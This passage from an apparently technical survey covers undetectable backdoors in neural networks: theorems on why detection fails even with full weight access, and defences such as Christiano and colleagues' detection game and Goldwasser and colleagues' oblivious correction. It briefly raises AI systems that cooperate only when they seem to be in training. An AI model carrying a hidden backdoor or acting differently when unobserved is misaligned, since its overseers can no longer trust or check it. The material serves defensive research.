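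- For networks with one hidden layer of random weights and the function max(0, z), the same holds if sparse PCA is hard. Sparse PCA is the problem of detecting slight extra variation in data along a hidden direction that involves only a few coordinates.

The first result covers every architecture used in practice, but it does not guarantee that the backdoor stays hidden from a user who can read the weights, so it is most relevant to models behind a paid interface. The other two results hold even when the user has the weights, but they apply only to networks with a single hidden layer of random weights, which few people deploy.

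Undetectable backdoors also affect robustness certificates. If an attacker can plant one in networks from a training method that makes them robust to small input changes, no efficient test can distinguish a robust network from one whose answer to every input can be changed by slightly altering that input.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) proves a result much closer to practice, for pre-trained image classifiers that end in fully connected layers, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. Again assuming that sparse PCA is hard, no efficient test can detect the backdoor, even with access to all the weights. In experiments on nine combinations of three architectures and three datasets, Neural Cleanse and two other detectors had an average advantage of 0.12, where guessing scores 0.

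This theorem compares the backdoored network with a clean network whose weights have had random noise added, not with the original clean network. Choudhary and colleagues argue that the noisy version is also clean because, under a condition on how confident the network is, it gives the same answers. A detector that flags it therefore raises a false alarm. But honest publishers don't normally add such noise, so a user might not mind such false alarms. The theorem does not rule out a test that detects the noise itself, and a user with the original weights could compare them with the weights they received.

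The backdoored networks were also 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points less accurate than the originals on clean images. If the noisy reference networks really were as accurate as the originals, a user who knew the expected accuracy could notice the larger drops with a few hundred test images. This is consistent with the theorem, which implies only that an efficient test's advantage shrinks towards zero as the layers get wider and gives no numerical limit for a particular ResNet-18.

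Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, claim undetectability even against unlimited computing. Their theorem covers deep networks with whole-number inputs, a fixed random first layer that reduces n inputs to m values, and later layers that neither stretch nor shrink distances too much. The tester has all the weights. The total variation distance between honest and backdoored networks is at most of order

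√(m/n),

apart from logarithmic factors, and this part needs no unproved assumption. If the hidden factors were equal to 1, a network that reduced a million inputs to 100 values would have a distance of 0.01. A test with a false-positive rate of 1% could then detect at most 2% of backdoored networks. With 784 inputs and 196 values, the distance could be as high as 0.5, which is little protection for an attacker. Bogdanov and colleagues also show that an efficient test can achieve an advantage of about √(m/n), so the backdoor is not perfectly hidden.

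Unlike the triggers in earlier sections, this backdoor lets the attacker turn any input into a clearly different one that gets almost the same output. Networks of this class without a backdoor also contain such pairs of inputs, so even a tester with unlimited computing power who found a pair by exhaustive search would have no evidence that anyone had planted it. The theorem does need a cryptographic assumption to show that nobody without the secret can find comparable pairs efficiently.

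That second part matters because an undetectable backdoor can still give the attacker no special power. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that in the 2022 result for random Fourier features, someone without the key can efficiently produce stronger manipulations than the key holder.

Most deployed networks fall outside the class that Bogdanov and colleagues consider. Their first layer is usually trained, and the common function max(0, z) turns all negative values into zero, so it can erase large differences between them. Bogdanov and colleagues suspect that the result extends to other random first layers but have not proved it.

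Work from 2024 extended computational undetectability to a class of neural networks and language models, even when the detector has access to the weights. The construction relies on program obfuscation that is far too slow for practical use, and even models without a backdoor have to contain obfuscated circuits.

### When a defender can win

A defender has a better chance of recognizing a trigger when an input containing it arrives than of finding a backdoor in advance. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this problem as a game about yes-or-no classifiers from a known class:

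1. An attacker who knows the defender's method chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from the class.
2. Chance picks a trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must give a different answer from f on x*, but may differ from f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each with probability ½, and has to decide which it is. The defender can see the whole function and run it on other inputs.

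The random trigger is essential because if the attacker could choose f after learning x*, the original and backdoored functions could look identical to the defender. For example, suppose every function in the class answers "yes" to exactly one input. The attacker could choose an original function that answers "yes" only to x*, then "backdoor" it by moving the "yes" to another input. The defender would see a function with one "yes" in either case and could not tell whether it was the original.

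A defender with unlimited computing power can win this game if ε is small compared with 1/d, where d is the VC dimension of the class. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. For functions that output "yes" above some threshold on a line, d = 1, because they can give a single point either label but can't label the lower of two points "yes" and the higher one "no".

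The defence works by learning a replacement for the suspect function. The defender labels a random sample of inputs with the suspect function, uses them to predict the label of the input in question, and repeats this with new samples. If most of the predictions disagree with the suspect function's answer, the defender raises an alarm. Each sample has to be large enough to learn from, but small enough that it usually contains none of the altered inputs.

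The proof limits the probability of a wrong decision to roughly 15dε when each sample has about 1/(5ε) examples and there are many repetitions. For d = 100 and ε = 1 in 100,000, each sample has 20,000 examples and the defender is wrong at most about 1.5% of the time. Christiano and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor.

The guarantee is less encouraging for neural networks. The digit classifier of Gu and colleagues has about 281,000 weights and biases. If its VC dimension were about the same, the guarantee would be better than guessing only for backdoors that change fewer than one answer in eight million. Their backdoored and clean networks had error rates of 0.48% and 0.50%, so they must have disagreed on at least one clean image in 5,000. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the defence works on such a network, though it might.

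The general method takes exponential time. But if an efficient algorithm can learn a class from examples, the defender can use it to make the whole defence efficient. Some classes that can't be learned efficiently can still be defended efficiently. The proven examples of such classes are artificial, and Christiano and colleagues consider finding a natural one a central open problem.

Decision trees are a natural example in which defence is faster than learning. A decision tree puts an input through a series of yes-or-no questions until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, a leaf reached after k questions receives a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of them. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, the probability that a random input needs 20 or more questions is therefore at most 1,000/2²⁰, or about 0.1%.

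If a backdoor may change at most one answer in 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion), the original and backdoored trees must make at least 40 tests on the trigger in total, because otherwise they would disagree on too many inputs. The original tree almost always makes fewer than 20, so the backdoored tree must make more than 20. The defender can count the tests and raise an alarm at 20. This takes no longer than running the tree once and requires no clean data.

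Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it examines how the function reaches its answer. It resembles the activation detectors described earlier, but it comes with a proof. Extending the proof to other functions is difficult. Christiano and colleagues give an example of a backdoored logical formula in which every component receives ordinary-looking inputs, so checking each component separately for unusual activity would miss the backdoor.

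Backdoors can also be undetectable in logical circuits of reasonable size, a class broad enough to include practical neural networks. If certain cryptographic tools exist, including program obfuscation, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing, even when the attacker changes the answer to only one input. A defender with unlimited computing power could easily detect the same backdoor. For circuits that take a million bits to describe and have 100 input bits, the limit of 15dε is about 10⁻²³.

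Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce a circuit obfuscated in this way. The game's random trigger is also unrealistic, since real attackers choose their own. The researchers are mainly interested in AI systems that might learn to cooperate only when they appear to be in training. The trigger would not be random in that case either, and the researchers expect mechanistic defences to carry over to it better than defences based on learning.

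### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender could treat every downloaded network with a procedure that removes any backdoor and does no harm if there is none. It would then no longer matter whether a detector could have found the backdoor.

In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues considered three defenses. The buyer can demand proof that the seller ran the agreed training algorithm, but the proof must also cover the random numbers used, and it doesn't help if the buyer relies on the seller to design the training. The buyer can train the network a little further, but some backdoors survive this. Choudhary and colleagues also found that fine-tuning weakened their backdoor inconsistently. The buyer can add noise to each input, as in CBD, but this works only if the buyer knows roughly how large the attacker's changes to the input are, and an attacker who knows the noise can plan for it.

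*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) uses an older idea from computer science. Suppose a program that adds numbers modulo 100 gives wrong answers to a random 15% of questions. To calculate 7 + 5 despite these errors, a user chooses a random number, say 38, and asks the program for 7 + 38, which is 45, and 5 − 38, which is 67 modulo 100. The user then asks for 45 + 67, which gives 12. Each of the three questions has a 15% chance of a wrong answer, so the result is wrong at most 45% of the time. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely, and the user doesn't need to know which questions the program gets wrong.

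This defense applies to models whose correct answers are close to a linear function of n inputs. To get an answer for an input x*, the defender queries the model at two other points on a straight line through x* and extrapolates from the two answers. If the model gives 14 at distance 4 from x* and 20 at distance 6 in the same direction, the answer at x* should be 2. A backdoor might make the model give 500 at x*, but the defender never queries it there. Repeating this with other pairs of points and taking the median removes the effect of occasional bad answers.

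The defender chooses the points so that each one, taken alone, is distributed like an ordinary input. The model is accurate on most ordinary inputs, so the attacker can't have corrupted many of them. Adding noise to x* lacks this protection, because an attacker who targets x* can corrupt all the points near it without noticeably reducing the model's overall accuracy.

The method needs no labelled data, and the number of queries doesn't grow with n, whereas learning a linear function from scratch takes at least on the order of n examples. But extending the line magnifies errors. To guarantee an answer within δ, the model must be accurate to within δ/(20n) on most inputs, which is 0.0005 for n = 100 and δ = 1. The attacker can still choose where the answer falls within the margin δ. If the errors in the true labels are random and independent, an improved version removes this systematic bias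 and magnifies errors less.

For polynomials of degree d in n inputs, errors can grow by a factor of order (nd²)ᵈ. With 100 inputs and degree 3, that is about 700 million, ignoring constant factors.

Another method produces a whole clean model instead of one answer at a time. It works for functions, such as shallow decision trees, that depend mainly on a few simple patterns in yes-or-no inputs. The defender uses the suspect model only to find which patterns matter, then estimates their effects from clean data. The defender will find the same patterns in any accurate model, with or without a backdoor, so the attacker has almost no influence on the result.

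Goldwasser and colleagues define security the same way. The defender's output must be nearly the same as it would have been with any other sufficiently accurate model. They assume nothing about the suspect model that the defender can't check, since its accuracy is easy to measure on a random sample. Their only security assumption is that the true labels have a simple enough structure. They also prove that no method can work for every data distribution.

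Their attacker chooses the trigger but does not control the data distribution. In one respect, this is more realistic than the game of Christiano and colleagues, where the attacker chooses the data distribution and the trigger is picked at random.

The functions are much simpler than those people normally use deep networks for. The method for linear functions also assumes that ordinary inputs are spread evenly over a convex region, so that points on a line between two inputs are inputs too. Most points on a line between two photographs are blends that no camera would produce, and a classifier may be inaccurate on them. The method is more plausible for a simple risk score based on a few measurements, but a buyer who needs only that could often train a model without help. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could one day work on real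 models.
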